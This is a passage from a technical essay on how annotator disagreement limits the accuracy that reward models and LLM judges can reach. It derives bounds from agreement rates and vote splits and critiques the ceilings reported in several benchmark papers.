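| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

All 12 models matched or beat human agreement on the tasks where people agreed least, but on the other tasks most of the range of model scores lies below human agreement. The condition c > m predicts this. When people agree often, one person already picks the favorite most of the time, so a model has little noise to remove.

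The human benchmark may have been low. The three people were the study's authors, who worked without practice or discussion, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more. When they clarified the instructions for one task, alpha between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The models also improved, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64, approaching the new human figure but not exceeding it.

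Two smaller studies fit the same pattern. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a language model judged whether AI responses broke a given rule. People agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time and with the model 86.7 percent of the time. If the majority were the same size on every item, the model would have to pick the majority answer on more than 94 percent of items to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The human figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so the 2.2-point gap is too small to show which agreement rate is really higher.

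*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) is at the other extreme, with a kappa of only 0.17 between human raters. Every model's kappa with the study's expert was slightly higher. The paper nevertheless says the human figure "caps everything", because no judge can be validated against labels that people don't agree on. That is a fair point about validation, but 0.17 didn't cap the models' agreement with the expert.

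### Replacing a person with a model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The test removes one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining annotators. With two possible labels, the person and the model tie on an item if they choose the same label. If they choose different labels, whichever matches more of the remaining annotators is closer. The test is therefore close to a direct comparison of c with m, using the remaining annotators in place of the whole pool.

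A model passes the test if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person. Because of this allowance, a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with at least one way of writing the prompt. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, used the test with no allowance. On 50 answers, a judge that combined several language models came closer than each of three legal experts to the average grade of the other two.

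Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, use a different method, which also works if different people labeled different items. They replace one human label on each item with the model's and check whether agreement within the panel falls. A panel of three contains three pairs of labels, and the replacement changes two of them. If the model matches a single person with probability a, average agreement goes from p to

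(p + 2a)/3

which is higher than p exactly when a > p. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha instead of raw agreement, but the logic is much the same.

They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10 percent, but in many passing cases agreement increased. A failure doesn't prove the model was worse than a person, because the test requires positive evidence that it wasn't. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume a current model will beat human agreement on a new task.

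### Agreement between models

Two models that always picked the response most people prefer would agree with each other every time, however divided people were. High agreement between models can therefore result from removing noise, but it can also come from a shared mistake. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with people's preferences about 70 percent of the time and with each other about 80 percent. All three also leaned toward whichever response came second. People chose the second response about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the agreement between the models may reflect this bias, so measuring that agreement can't replace comparing the models' choices with people's labels.

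### A head start for the human

Comparing people and models against a majority vote can favor the people if each person's own vote counts toward the majority. For *R^3* (2026), a project that trains robots to reason in language, three people and three AI models scored 100 responses. On average, a person matched the majority vote of all three people, themselves included, 94.7 percent of the time. The models, which had no vote, matched it between 90 and 93 percent of the time.

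On a 70/30 pair, a member of a three-person panel matches the panel's majority 79 percent of the time on average, partly because the member's own vote counts toward that majority. A fourth person, whose vote doesn't count, would match it only 61.4 percent of the time. A perfect model, which always picks the response most people prefer, matches it 78.4 percent of the time and so appears slightly worse than a panel member. The model trails panel members whenever less than about 71 percent of people prefer the more popular response, and it leads them on more lopsided pairs. Calderon and colleagues remove the members' advantage by leaving each person's vote out of the majority they have to match.

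## What do extra labels per pair reveal about the ceiling?

Two labels per pair leave a wide range for the single-label ceiling because they show how often people agree overall, but not how that agreement is spread across pairs. A third label doesn't narrow the range, but a fourth does, in one example from 11 points to under 3. With many labels per pair, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly from the vote shares, but with only a few, this estimate is too high.

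Margins can differ widely within one dataset. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries that 22 people judged. One pair split 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. The difference is clear with 22 votes, but two labelers would still agree on the first pair about half the time. A single match between two labels is therefore weak evidence of a pair's margin.

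### A third label adds nothing

With only two possible answers, three people either all agree or split 2–1. If they all agree, each of the three possible pairings of labelers is a match. If they split 2–1, one pairing in three is a match. Writing U for the fraction of pairs on which all three agree,

p = U + (1 − U)/3, so U = (3p − 1)/2

The unanimity rate among three labelers follows from p, the rate at which two labelers agree. At p = 0.73 it is 59.5 percent, whether every pair splits 84/16 or the dataset mixes even splits with unanimous pairs. This relationship follows from counting alone, so it holds even if the labelers influenced each other. A third label does make the estimate of p more precise.

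*TripScore* tested its assumption of equal noise by comparing the observed rate of unanimity among three annotators with the predicted rate. Such a test would always pass when annotators choose between only two options.

### What a fourth label adds

For a pair with majority share m, four independent labels all match with probability m⁴ + (1 − m)⁴. Substituting m = (1 + d)/2 and averaging over pairs gives the chance of a 4–0 vote, and the other two splits follow in the same way:

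- 4–0: (1 + 6E[d²] + E[d⁴])/8
- 3–1: (1 − E[d⁴])/2
- 2–2: 3(1 − 2E[d²] + E[d⁴])/8

The new quantity is E[d⁴], the average fourth power of the margin. Together with E[d²], which p already gives, it shows how unevenly agreement is spread across pairs. For a given E[d²], E[d⁴] ranges from (E[d²])², when every pair has the same margin, to E[d²], when every margin is 0 or 1.

Write a for E[d²] and b for E[d⁴]. The lower bound on the average margin comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice. It gives a² ≤ E[d]·E[d³] and (E[d³])² ≤ ab, and combining them gives

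E[d] ≥ a√(a/b)

For the upper bound, take any positive number s. The product (d − s)²(1 − d)(d + 1 + 2s) can't be negative when d lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying it out, averaging over pairs and choosing s = √((a − b)/(1 − a)) gives

E[d] ≤ (a + s)/(1 + s)

As before, the ceiling is (1 + E[d])/2. The lower bound is exact when labelers split evenly on some pairs and the rest share one margin, and the upper bound is exact when labelers are unanimous on some pairs and the rest share one margin.

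Three invented datasets with p = 0.73 show how much the fourth label helps:

| Dataset | 4–0 votes | 3–1 votes | 2–2 votes | Ceiling implied by the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 84/16 | 49.6% | 39.4% | 10.9% | 83.9% |
| 72% of pairs split 90/10, the rest evenly | 50.7% | 35.3% | 14.0% | 78.8–82.6% |
| 46% of pairs unanimous, the rest split evenly | 52.8% | 27.0% | 20.3% | 73.0% |

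Two labels per pair would give a range of 73 to 83.9 percent for the ceiling in all three datasets. Four labels per pair determine the ceiling exactly for the two datasets at the extremes and narrow the range for the third to about 4 points.

The rate of 3–1 votes varies most, from 27 to 39 percent, and is enough to determine E[d⁴]. If 1,000 pairs have four labels each and about 35 percent of them split 3–1, the standard error of the estimate of E[d⁴] is about 0.03. If p is known, an error of that size moves the lower end of the range by about 1.5 points.

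A fifth label again adds nothing new, and a sixth adds E[d⁶]. Only even powers appear because swapping the names of the two responses reverses the sign of a margin without changing how the vote split. No finite number of labels per pair determines the ceiling for every dataset, but every two additional labels can narrow the range of its possible values.

### An example from summarization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. They usually collected one label per comparison, but gave some comparisons to several labelers to check quality. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 72 percent of the time, while the most common answer among three labelers agreed with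 a researcher 77 percent of the time.

Testing a panel of three against another person involves four labels, so these figures contain information about E[d⁴]. Suppose the researchers and labelers form one pool. A majority of three matches a further person with probability

1/2 + (3E[d²] − E[d⁴])/4

Subtracting p leaves the gain from using three labels instead of one:

gain = (E[d²] − E[d⁴])/4

Agreement of 72 percent gives E[d²] = 0.44. A gain of 5 points then gives E[d⁴] = 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24, and the bounds on the average margin are

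- lower: 0.44 × √(0.44/0.24) ≈ 0.596
- upper: s = √(0.20/0.56) ≈ 0.598, so (0.44 + 0.598)/1.598 ≈ 0.649

The agreement rate p alone puts the single-label ceiling between 72.0 and 83.2 percent. Voting over extra labels helps most when every pair has the same margin, and not at all when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. At this agreement rate, the largest possible gain is 6.2 points. The observed gain was close to that, so the ceiling must be near the top of the range, between 79.8 and 82.5 percent.

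But the published percentages are rounded, so the true rates could be anywhere from 71.5 to 72.5 percent and from 76.5 to 77.5 percent. This widens the range for the ceiling to 78.0–82.8 percent.

Sampling error matters more. Stiennon and colleagues give no standard errors for the rise from 72 to 77 percent, but their standard errors for similar comparisons between labelers and researchers are 2 or 3 points. If the true gain were 3 points instead of 5, the ceiling would be between 75.8 and 80.9 percent. If it were the full 6.2 points, the ceiling would be 83.2 percent. So an error of about 2 points in the gain widens the range to roughly 76 to 83 percent, which is still narrower than before.

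The assumption of a single pool is also questionable. The researchers trained the labelers, gave them feedback and kept those whose labels matched the researchers' own often enough. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. These figures show no clear difference between the groups but are too imprecise to rule one out.

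### Panels of labelers

The same paper also uses panels of at least three labelers to predict the answer of another labeler from the same group. The table gives the results for four sets of summaries, along with the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, the larger of the two main models.

| Source of the summaries | Two labelers agree | Panel matches a labeler | Gain, in points | Largest possible gain with three members | Reward model matches a labeler |
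|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller supervised model, Reddit posts | 68.6% | 74.4% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 70.8% |
| Larger supervised model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 73.1% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 69.7% |
| Model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 60.4% | 66.0% | 5.6 | 4.1 | 62.3% |
| Larger supervised model, news articles | 66.9% | 74.5% | 7.6 | 5.6 | 66.5% |

Two of the gains are larger than a panel of three could produce, though some panels may have been bigger. Both panel figures have standard errors of about 7 points, so the gains are too noisy to give a useful estimate of E[d⁴].

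A panel's expected accuracy is also a lower bound on the ceiling, because a panel is one method of predicting a person's answer. In the first row, which has the smallest standard errors, the panel scored 74.4 percent and the reward model 70.8 percent. The reward model therefore probably still had room to improve, even though it had already passed the agreement rate of 68.6 percent.

### Five votes from graphic designers

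*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports how often votes split each way, which makes the calculation more direct. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. Across 4,320 pairs, 17.3 percent of panel votes were 5–0, 36.1 percent were 4–1 and 46.6 percent were 3–2.

Five people form ten pairings. All ten match in a 5–0 vote, six match in a 4–1 vote and four match in a 3–2 vote, so

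p = 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 ≈ 0.576

This gives E[d²] = 0.152. The chance of a 5–0 vote is (1 + 10E[d²] + 5E[d⁴])/16, so E[d⁴] ≈ 0.050. The ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is then between 63.3 and 68.5 percent, compared with a range of 57.6 to 69.5 percent from p alone.

These bounds rest on the assumption that the designers' votes are independent draws from a large pool. But the same five people judged every pair in their half of the study, and one designer in each panel tended to disagree with the rest, so the result may not apply to other designers.

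MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses, has four labels per pair, but its published figures don't fit the formula as neatly. Labelers could call a tie, so there are three possible answers instead of two. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts about 39 percent of the pairs as having diverging preferences, but leaves out disagreements in which no one had more than a slight preference. That figure can't be converted into rates of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 votes.

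Two of the four labels on each MultiPref pair come from crowdworkers and two from experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 27.6 percent of pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs.

Pooling labels from two different groups can invalidate the calculation. In the extreme case where all experts prefer A and all crowdworkers prefer B, every vote is 2–2. With no 3–1 votes, the formula gives E[d⁴] = 1, as if every pair were unanimous. But only two of the six pairings of labelers agree, so p would be 1/3 and E[d²] would be negative, which is impossible. Milder differences between groups could distort the answer without producing an impossible value.

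If experts and crowdworkers were one pool, both experts would disagree with both crowdworkers in a third of the 2–2 votes with no tie labels, and each group would be split in the rest. Anyone with the individual labels could check this before applying the formula.

### Estimating the ceiling from vote shares

The highest possible accuracy on one person's label is the average majority share. With enough labels on each pair, one can estimate it by averaging the measured shares, without E[d²] or E[d⁴]. To estimate the Bayes error, Ishida and colleagues propose the equivalent method of averaging the minority share. This method requires only the shares, not the responses or a trained model.

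If the shares are exact, the estimate is right on average, and by their bound, 1,000 pairs are enough to put it within about 2.1 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence.

The extra labels must come from the same process as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10H, which has around 50 labels for each of 10,000 small images, after grouping the categories into two classes. An image classifier appeared to have a lower error than the estimated minimum. The original test labels came from people who had found the images by searching for a category name, before the images were shrunk. The people who supplied the 50 labels saw only the shrunken images, which were harder to recognize. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from those 50, its error was about equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum.

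Researchers collected multiple labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A classifier had an error of 3.85 percent on labels drawn from that collection, where the estimated minimum was 3.48 percent. Similarly, the ceiling for preference data should be estimated from the people whose labels will test the reward model.

### Why a few labels make the ceiling look too high

When there are few labels per pair, the observed majority share is usually larger than the true one, because the observed majority is whichever response happened to get more votes, so chance imbalances in either direction count as agreement. A single label always gives a share of 100 percent. Three labels on an evenly split pair give either two thirds or 100 percent, although the true share is 50 percent.

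This table gives the average observed majority share for three kinds of pair:

| Labels per pair | True split 50/50 | True split 70/30 | True split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 71.2% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

With two or three labels per pair, the average observed share is always (1 + p)/2. For three labels, this follows from the unanimity rate:

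U + (2/3)(1 − U) = (1 + p)/2

Plugging in shares from two or three labels gives the looser of the two limits on accuracy, which applies even to a model that has memorized the test set. At p = 0.73, this limit is 86.5 percent, while the true ceiling is at most 83.9 percent. The result therefore only restates p and is too high to serve as an estimate of the ceiling.

*TASTE*, which collects five labels per pair, reports a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1 percent and describes it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But its formula calculates the observed majority share, which includes the designer's own vote. Based on the same votes, a model can correctly predict one designer's choice at most 68.5 percent of the time.

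A designer agrees with the majority of the other four only 60.2 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a match, compared with 74.1 percent when the majority includes the designer's own vote. The figure falls because of 3–2 votes, where a designer on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other response. Zhu and colleagues compare the 74.1 percent with a model's accuracy on the panel's majority vote, which has a different ceiling from either figure.

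### Correcting the estimate

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimated minimum error is never too high on average. They also limit how far it can fall short. With k labels on an item with majority share m, the average shortfall is at most the smaller of

m(1 − m)/((2m − 1)k) and √(π/(2k))

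With k labels per pair, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k on lopsided items, so doubling the labels halves it. Halving it on evenly split items takes four times as many labels, because there it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. For a 70/30 pair with five labels, the limit is 10.5 points and the actual shortfall is 4.6 points.

This makes the method much more reliable for easy tasks than for preferences. Ushio and colleagues show that the shortfall is under 0.3 points on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image and few ambiguous cases. With only five labels per pair and a minimum error that could be as high as 30 percent, the same formula gives a limit of about 56 points, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

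Ishida and colleagues offer a correction that works even with one label per pair, if we know which response is the favorite. We then count the fraction of labels that go against the favorite. This fraction is right on average because we don't have to guess the favorite from noisy votes. But if we knew the favorite on every pair, we would already have the ideal model.

Another approach starts from estimated probabilities, such as a reward model's predictions, and adjusts them to fit observed labels. Predictions are calibrated if they match how often people pick each response. For example, among pairs where the first response is given a 70 percent chance, people should pick it 70 percent of the time. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated predictions can still give the wrong ceiling. If people pick the first response half the time overall, predicting 50 percent for every pair is calibrated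 but implies a ceiling of 50 percent, however much people agree.

Isotonic calibration adjusts predicted probabilities without reversing their order. It has been shown to give the right estimate of the ceiling, with enough data, if the original predictions rank items correctly. For preference data, the reward model would have to rank pairs correctly by the fraction of people who prefer response A. A model that hasn't learned people's preferences well won't do this, so its calibrated predictions will tend to make the ceiling look too low.

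The choice of correction can decide whether a model seems to have reached its limit. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of 3.4 people labeled the emotion in each text. A public classifier made errors on 38.8 percent of texts when it had to choose among seven categories. Inoshita calculated how much of the error was irreducible by dividing the estimated minimum error by the classifier's error:

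| Method of estimating the minimum error | Irreducible share of the classifier's error |
|---|---|
| Observed shares, after removing estimated labeling mistakes | 0.38 |
| Observed shares | about 0.52 |
| Two methods that correct for having few labels, with or without removing mistakes | 0.90 to 1.03 |

One of the correction methods adjusts each text's shares using patterns across the whole dataset. The other was designed to estimate uncertainty from small samples. A share above 1 is impossible if the estimate is right, because it would mean the classifier makes fewer errors than the best possible one. Inoshita treats such a result as a sign of a faulty estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatched test, not of superhuman performance.

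The lowest estimate suggests that most of the error is fixable, and the highest suggests that none of it is. Inoshita therefore firmly claims only that at least about 33 percent of the error is irreducible. The methods disagreed less when each text had more labels. Their estimates of the minimum error differed by about 5 percentage points in a dataset with about 8.5 labels per text, compared with about 10 for GoEmotions with four categories.

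On a separate set of yes-or-no labels for individual emotions, the method from Ishida and colleagues and a simplified version of the isotonic method both estimated the minimum error at 2.7 percent, the same as using the observed shares without correction. The two bias-corrected estimates were 3.7 and 11.2 percent.

### Splitting the labelers

Using the same labels to choose the favorite and to measure how often people agree with it is one reason the estimated ceiling can be too high. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B, but all five labelers choose A. The observed share is 100 percent, which implies that the best model should match everyone, but the next five people might vote 3–2.

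The remedy is to divide the labelers on each pair into two groups and test the first group's majority choice against the second group's labels. Because the second group had no part in making that choice, the result is a fair estimate of how well a panel of the first group's size predicts a new person's label. On average, this estimate can't exceed the true ceiling. On a 70/30 pair, where the ceiling is 70 percent, a panel of three scores 61.4 percent on new labels, while the average observed majority share among three labels is 79 percent.

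In *TASTE*, the two methods give 60.2 and 74.1 percent. The ceiling should lie between these figures, and the range calculated from the vote splits falls between them, at 63.3 to 68.5 percent.

Inoshita splits the annotators at random and puts the extra one in the estimation group when the number is odd, so a text with three labels has two for estimating the ceiling and one for testing. The classifier is scored on the testing labels too, which keeps chance errors in those labels from affecting the ceiling. But the split doesn't remove the bias from having few labels. With two labels in the estimation group, the average observed share is still (1 + p)/2, so the estimate needs a correction.

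Even when the labels on each item are split, the classifier may have trained on other texts labeled by the same people, as Inoshita points out. It could then have learned their habits, which a ceiling for randomly drawn labelers doesn't account for.

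## What changes when the test label is a majority vote?

A majority vote picks the response most labelers prefer more often than a single labeler does, so the best possible model scores higher against votes than against single labels. If two labelers agree 73 percent of the time, that model's accuracy is at most 83.9 percent against one label, 93.1 percent against a vote of three, and 96.8 percent against a vote of five. It could be as low as 73 percent however many people vote, because a vote on an evenly split pair is still random.

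### Condorcet's calculation

Suppose a fraction m of the pool prefers A, and three labelers vote. A wins if all three choose it, which has probability m³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3m²(1 − m). The total is

m³ + 3m²(1 − m) = 3m² − 2m³

On a 70/30 pair this is 78.4 percent. To see where the gain over a single label comes from, start with one vote and add two more. The result changes only if both newcomers oppose the first voter. They turn a vote for B into a win for A with probability (1 − m)m², and a vote for A into a win for B with probability m(1 − m)². The difference is

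m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

This gain is zero for even splits and for unanimous pairs. It peaks at 9.6 percentage points when the pool splits about 79/21.

For any odd number of labelers k, the chance that the majority picks the favorite is the sum of C(k, j) mʲ(1 − m)ᵏ⁻ʲ over every j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j labelers pick the favorite.

The Marquis de Condorcet published this kind of calculation in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his theorem. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If so, the majority in an odd-sized group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

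The theorem's independence assumption is often doubtful. Jurors who never speak to each other still see the same evidence, and misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that independence becomes more plausible once we hold such shared influences fixed, but most voters will then be wrong in some cases. Preference labels avoid this dilemma if "right" means "what most of the pool prefers", because the calculation holds the pair of responses fixed and the majority preference is right by definition. The dilemma returns if the label is supposed to show which response is actually better, because if 60 percent of people prefer the worse response, a larger panel is more likely to pick it.

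### What p says about the ceiling

The best strategy is still to pick the pool's favorite on every pair, since a vote picks it at least half the time. The majority-label ceiling is therefore the average chance that the vote picks the favorite. Let Gₖ be that chance minus the chance that the vote picks the other response. In terms of the margin d,

- one label: G₁ = d
- three labels: G₃ = (3d − d³)/2
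- five labels: G₅ = (15d − 10d³ + 3d⁵)/8

and the ceiling is (1 + E[Gₖ])/2.

The agreement rate gives only E[d²], so it helps to plot Gₖ against d². One person's vote decides the majority only when the other k − 1 votes tie, which is less likely on lopsided pairs. The slope of Gₖ with respect to d is therefore proportional to (1 − d²) raised to the power (k − 1)/2. Dividing by 2d gives the slope with respect to d², which falls as d² grows, so the curve is concave as it rises from 0 to 1.

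Because the curve bends downward, it never drops below the straight line between its ends, so Gₖ ≥ d² on every pair. Averaging over pairs gives E[Gₖ] ≥ 2p − 1, which means the ceiling is at least p. By Jensen's inequality, the curve's average height is at most its height at the average point, so the ceiling is highest when every pair has the same margin, √(2p − 1).

| Agreement rate p, also the lowest possible ceiling | Highest ceiling, one label | Highest ceiling, vote of three | Highest ceiling, vote of five |
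|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| 73% | 83.9% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The range of possible ceilings widens as the panel grows, so p determines the ceiling less precisely for a majority vote than for a single label. At p = 0.73, the range is about 11 points wide for a single label and 24 points wide for a vote of five.

With a very large panel, the vote almost always picks the favorite unless the pool is evenly split, so the ceiling approaches 100 percent minus half the share of evenly split pairs. In the earlier example, where 72 percent of pairs split 90/10 and the rest split evenly, the ceiling is 78.8 percent for one label, 83.9 percent for three and 85.3 percent for five, and it never exceeds 85.9 percent.

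Pairs that are almost even approach this limit slowly. When people split 51/49 on a pair, the majority vote of a 101-person panel picks the more popular response only about 58 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent takes a panel of about 6,800 people.

### Ties

An even number of labelers can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a panel of four is no better than a panel of three. If one of the four votes is removed at random, a 4–0 or 3–1 vote keeps its winner, and a 2–2 vote becomes 2–1 for either response with equal probability, as with the coin toss. The same argument works for any even number, so two labels are equivalent to one, and six are equivalent to five. Counting a tie as half a correct answer gives the same expected score as the coin toss.

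Discarding ties has a larger effect because it removes mostly contested pairs. With two labels per pair, the share of pairs that remain is p, and the ceiling on them is

1/2 + E[d]/(2p)

At p = 0.73 this lies between 81.5 and 96.5 percent, compared with 73 to 83.9 percent when ties are broken by a coin flip. The same model can therefore score much higher on a benchmark that drops ties without predicting people's preferences any better.

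### Scores against votes and scores against people

Suppose labelers split about 84/16 on every pair and a model picks the favorite 90 percent of the time. The model matches one person's label 77.1 percent of the time, the majority vote of three people 84.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of five 87.4 percent of the time. Its score against the three-person vote is already above 83.9 percent, the highest score any model could expect against one person's label.

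Nakamura and colleagues compared the same model answers on the same texts with individual coders' labels and with the majority vote of three coders. Using the majority vote raised agreement between models and people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.08 on average. Comparing the majority of the models' answers with individual people's labels raised agreement by 0.07.

The agreement rate p is also the wrong human benchmark for a model's score against votes, since a person matches a vote more easily than they match another person. If labelers split 84/16 on every pair, p is 73 percent, but someone outside the panel matches a vote of three 79.2 percent of the time and a vote of five 81.7 percent. A model that matches the vote of five 78 percent of the time is well above p but does worse than an additional person would.

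A perfect score would require predicting how each particular panel voted. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels scored by accuracy, the ideal judge in their test reproduces the annotators' majority vote on every item. This usefully defines the top score, but a model that sees only the item can't reliably reach it when a new panel might vote the other way.

### Five designers and two proposed ceilings

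In *TASTE*, the graphic design dataset from Zhu and colleagues, panels of five voted 5–0 on 17.3 percent of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1 percent and 3–2 on 46.6 percent. Two members of the same panel therefore agreed 57.6 percent of the time on average, which puts the ceiling on accuracy measured against a majority vote of five between 57.6 and 83.0 percent.

If we also use E[d⁴], that range narrows to 70.1–80.8 percent. The lower figure applies if labelers split 79/21 on about 47 percent of pairs and evenly on the rest. The upper figure applies if they are unanimous on about 4 percent of pairs and split 67/33 on the rest.

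Zhu and colleagues instead propose two ceilings, 74.1 and 76.7 percent. They call the first "leave-one-out", but it is the average observed majority share, so it counts each designer's own vote.

Five coin tosses show how much the own vote matters. They split 3–2 with probability 20/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 5–0 with probability 2/32. The average majority share is

0.6 × 20/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 1 × 2/32 = 0.6875

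So five people answering at random would appear to set a ceiling of 69 percent, even though no model could expect to beat 50. The paper lists these probabilities correctly in an appendix, but a table in the main text understates the average share for random raters as 0.625, which is the probability of a 3–2 split. The designers' 74.1 percent is therefore about 5 points above chance, not 12.

With the own vote left out and ties counted as half, coin tosses score exactly 50 percent and the designers 60.2 percent.

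A model that had memorized the designers' votes would match 74.1 percent of the individual votes but 100 percent of the majority votes, which Zhu and colleagues use as the target.

Their second ceiling assumes that an ideal model matches every 5–0 and 4–1 vote and guesses on 3–2 votes:

0.173 + 0.361 + 0.466/2 = 0.767

Votes decided by coin toss also score 0.6875 on this formula. A 4–1 vote can come from an evenly split pool of labelers, and then no model can predict the winner better than chance. If 70 percent of the pool prefers one response, five labelers will still split 3–2 on the pair 44 percent of the time. An ideal model would match the majority in 70 percent of those 3–2 votes, because the response the pool prefers is more likely to be the one with three votes.

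The next table compares these ceilings with the expected accuracy of the best possible model, based on the same vote splits. It also shows the accuracy of the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices.

| Panel's vote | Trained model | First proposed ceiling | Second proposed ceiling | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65.3% | 100% | 100% | 90–98% |
| 4–1 | 60.0% | 80% | 100% | 76–90% |
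| 3–2 | 60.2% | 60% | 50% | 58–67% |
| All pairs | 61.1% | 74.1% | 76.7% | 70–81% |

Both proposed ceilings fall inside the range calculated for all pairs, but this is a coincidence, because neither formula measures the accuracy an ideal model could reach. Zhu and colleagues also advise treating any accuracy above 78 percent as suspect, but on these figures the best possible model might exceed 78 percent without any leaked test data.

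The first ceiling matters most for comparing the trained model with a person. A sixth designer from the same pool, with no vote on the panel, would match the panel's majority only about 62 percent of the time, which is close to the trained model's 61.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues, however, place the model about 13 points below a single designer.

They also conclude that it equals a random designer on 3–2 votes, where it scores 60.2 percent against their ceiling of 60 percent. The ceiling is 60 percent because three of the five designers are on the winning side of every 3–2 vote, so the ceiling does not measure how well a designer can predict the others.

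Most of the room for improvement is on pairs where the panel clearly agreed. The trained model matches about 65 percent of unanimous votes, and the best possible model would match at least 90 percent. Zhu and colleagues had found that changing the model's size and other training settings barely moved its overall accuracy from 58.3 percent. Letting the model examine both images together, instead of scoring each separately, raised accuracy to 61.1 percent, so disagreement among designers did not cause the earlier plateau.

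Nine existing models scored lower, between 49.9 and 54.3 percent against the same kind of vote. One of them was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. Disagreement among designers can't explain scores this low, because even the lower end of the calculated range is about 16 points above the highest of them.

In each half of the study, the same five designers supplied both training and test labels. If their tastes are predictable, a model could learn how that panel votes and exceed 80.8 percent.

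The pairs also aren't independent. Each designer compared four images for a prompt in six pairs, and Zhu and colleagues turned those choices into a single ranking. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. With 4,320 independent pairs, an accuracy near 61 percent would have a standard error of 0.7 points. If the six results for each prompt were perfectly correlated, there would be only 720 independent observations, and the standard error would be 1.8 points. The trained model's standard error is larger still because its score comes from a held-out part of the data. That score is also slightly optimistic because it is the best of several versions tested on the same part.

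### Other benchmarks that count a person's own vote

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested language models on 20 datasets with human judgments. For datasets with several judgments per item, they estimated an upper bound for the models by comparing individual people's answers with everyone's combined answers, including their own.

For one set of yes-or-no style judgments about dialogue in the Topical Chat dataset, this bound was a kappa of 0.58. The three annotators hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08. If the labels were balanced and two-way, three people answering at random would produce a kappa of 0.5 by this method. The models' kappas were between −0.03 and 0.05, and comparing them with 0.58 greatly exaggerates how much signal the models missed.

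Counting an annotator's own vote in the majority matters less on large panels. DICES, a collection of safety judgments, has roughly 70 to 120 annotators per item. Its two crowdsourced sets had alphas of 0.14 and 0.16, and the estimated bounds were 0.27 and 0.32. Even without the own-vote problem, a model can exceed a typical person's agreement with the majority. On ratings of machine-written recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the combined human rating was 0.78, above the supposed bound of 0.65. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that models may exceed the estimated bounds, and they attribute this to errors in the estimates.

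The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare computer models with several people's brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calculates an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable score. The upper bound comes from comparing each person's data with an average that includes that person, and the lower bound comes from leaving that person out of the average. This works because the models have to match individual people's data. It doesn't give a limit for matching the group average, which is the target in the language model benchmark.

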